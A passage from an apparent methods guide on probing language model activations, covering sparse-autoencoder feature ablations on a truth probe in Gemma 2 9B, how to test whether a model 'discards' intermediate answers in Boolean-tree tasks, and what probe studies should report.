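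Tiwari and colleagues tested features instead of neurons when they analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mainly affected the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

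Choosing the features on half the statements and testing them on the other half gave a smaller difference, 12.2% versus 8.5%. Features important only to the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected the answers most.

### One claim, checked

The claim that a model "discards" an intermediate answer after using it could mean that the answer is gone from later activations, that it is harder to read from them, or that the model no longer uses it. In the Boolean trees of Chun and colleagues, capacity falls soon after the model solves a node. This seems to be evidence for the claim, but how well it supports the claim depends on which meaning is intended.

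The first check is whether the measurements cover the point where the model uses an answer. In one of the paper's trees, the model solves nodes 5 and 6 and uses both answers at their parent, node 11. The published comparison with probes follows each answer for only two nodes after the model computes it. For node 5, those are nodes 6 and 7, so the comparison ends before the model uses the answer. A test of the claim should start the curves where the parent's result appears, which here is node 11.

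A flat probe curve from that point on would show that the answer is still present and rule out the first meaning. Each node needs its own accuracy baseline, because the trees are balanced between True and False at the root but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, the "and" of two independent coin tosses is False 75% of the time, so a probe that always answers False would score 75%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on True and on False, avoids this problem.

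A falling capacity would support the second meaning if the number of items stays the same and the shuffled baseline keeps the same proportion of True labels. It would not show that the model can no longer use the answer, since the model may read it along one of the few directions that still separate the True and False items.

Only an intervention can test the third meaning. After solving the tree, the model writes a summary that lists the value of every node, so it needs each answer at least once more. After the model solves a node's parent, a researcher could change the node's written result and let the model continue. If the summary repeats the altered value, the model is reading it from the text. If the summary gives the original value, the model either kept a copy in later activations or recomputed it from the original expression.

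The researcher could then remove the answer from the activations after the parent's result, check with a new probe that it is gone, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. If none of the model's later answers changed, this would support the claim that the model doesn't use those copies of the answer. Saying that the model has discarded the answer would still be misleading if the model can look it up in the text.

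The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that a node's value becomes harder to separate soon after the model computes it, although a trained probe can still decode it.

### What to report

A reader can evaluate such a claim only if the study reports the choices that could have produced the same numbers:

- **Sample size.** Give the number of items in each class and the number of independent templates or subjects behind them. Near the ceiling, also give the number of errors.
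- **Activations.** Name the layer, its width, the token, and whether the activations come before or after normalization. Jiang found that standard software for the Mamba architecture returns a vector that is one block out of date. It differs from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A study that probes one and changes the other is testing two different things.
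- **Regularization.** State the probe's objective, the type and strength of the penalty, the optimizer, the stopping rule and any rescaling of the coordinates.
- **Margin scaling.** Say whether the margin describes the nearest point or a typical one, whether the points are from the training set, and what the researcher subtracted or divided by.
- **Nulls.** Report the same measure with shuffled labels and in an untrained network. For interventions, include a direction fitted to scrambled labels and the actual sizes of the edits. Two directions of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes, because removing a direction changes an activation only by its component along that direction.
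- **Uncertainty.** Resample whole templates or subjects when items share them, and state the smallest change the study could have detected.
- **Choices made along the way.** List the layers, directions and strengths that the researchers tried. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer on separate data before seeing any effect of the intervention and analyzed each test set once. Otherwise, a researcher who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that appears to work.
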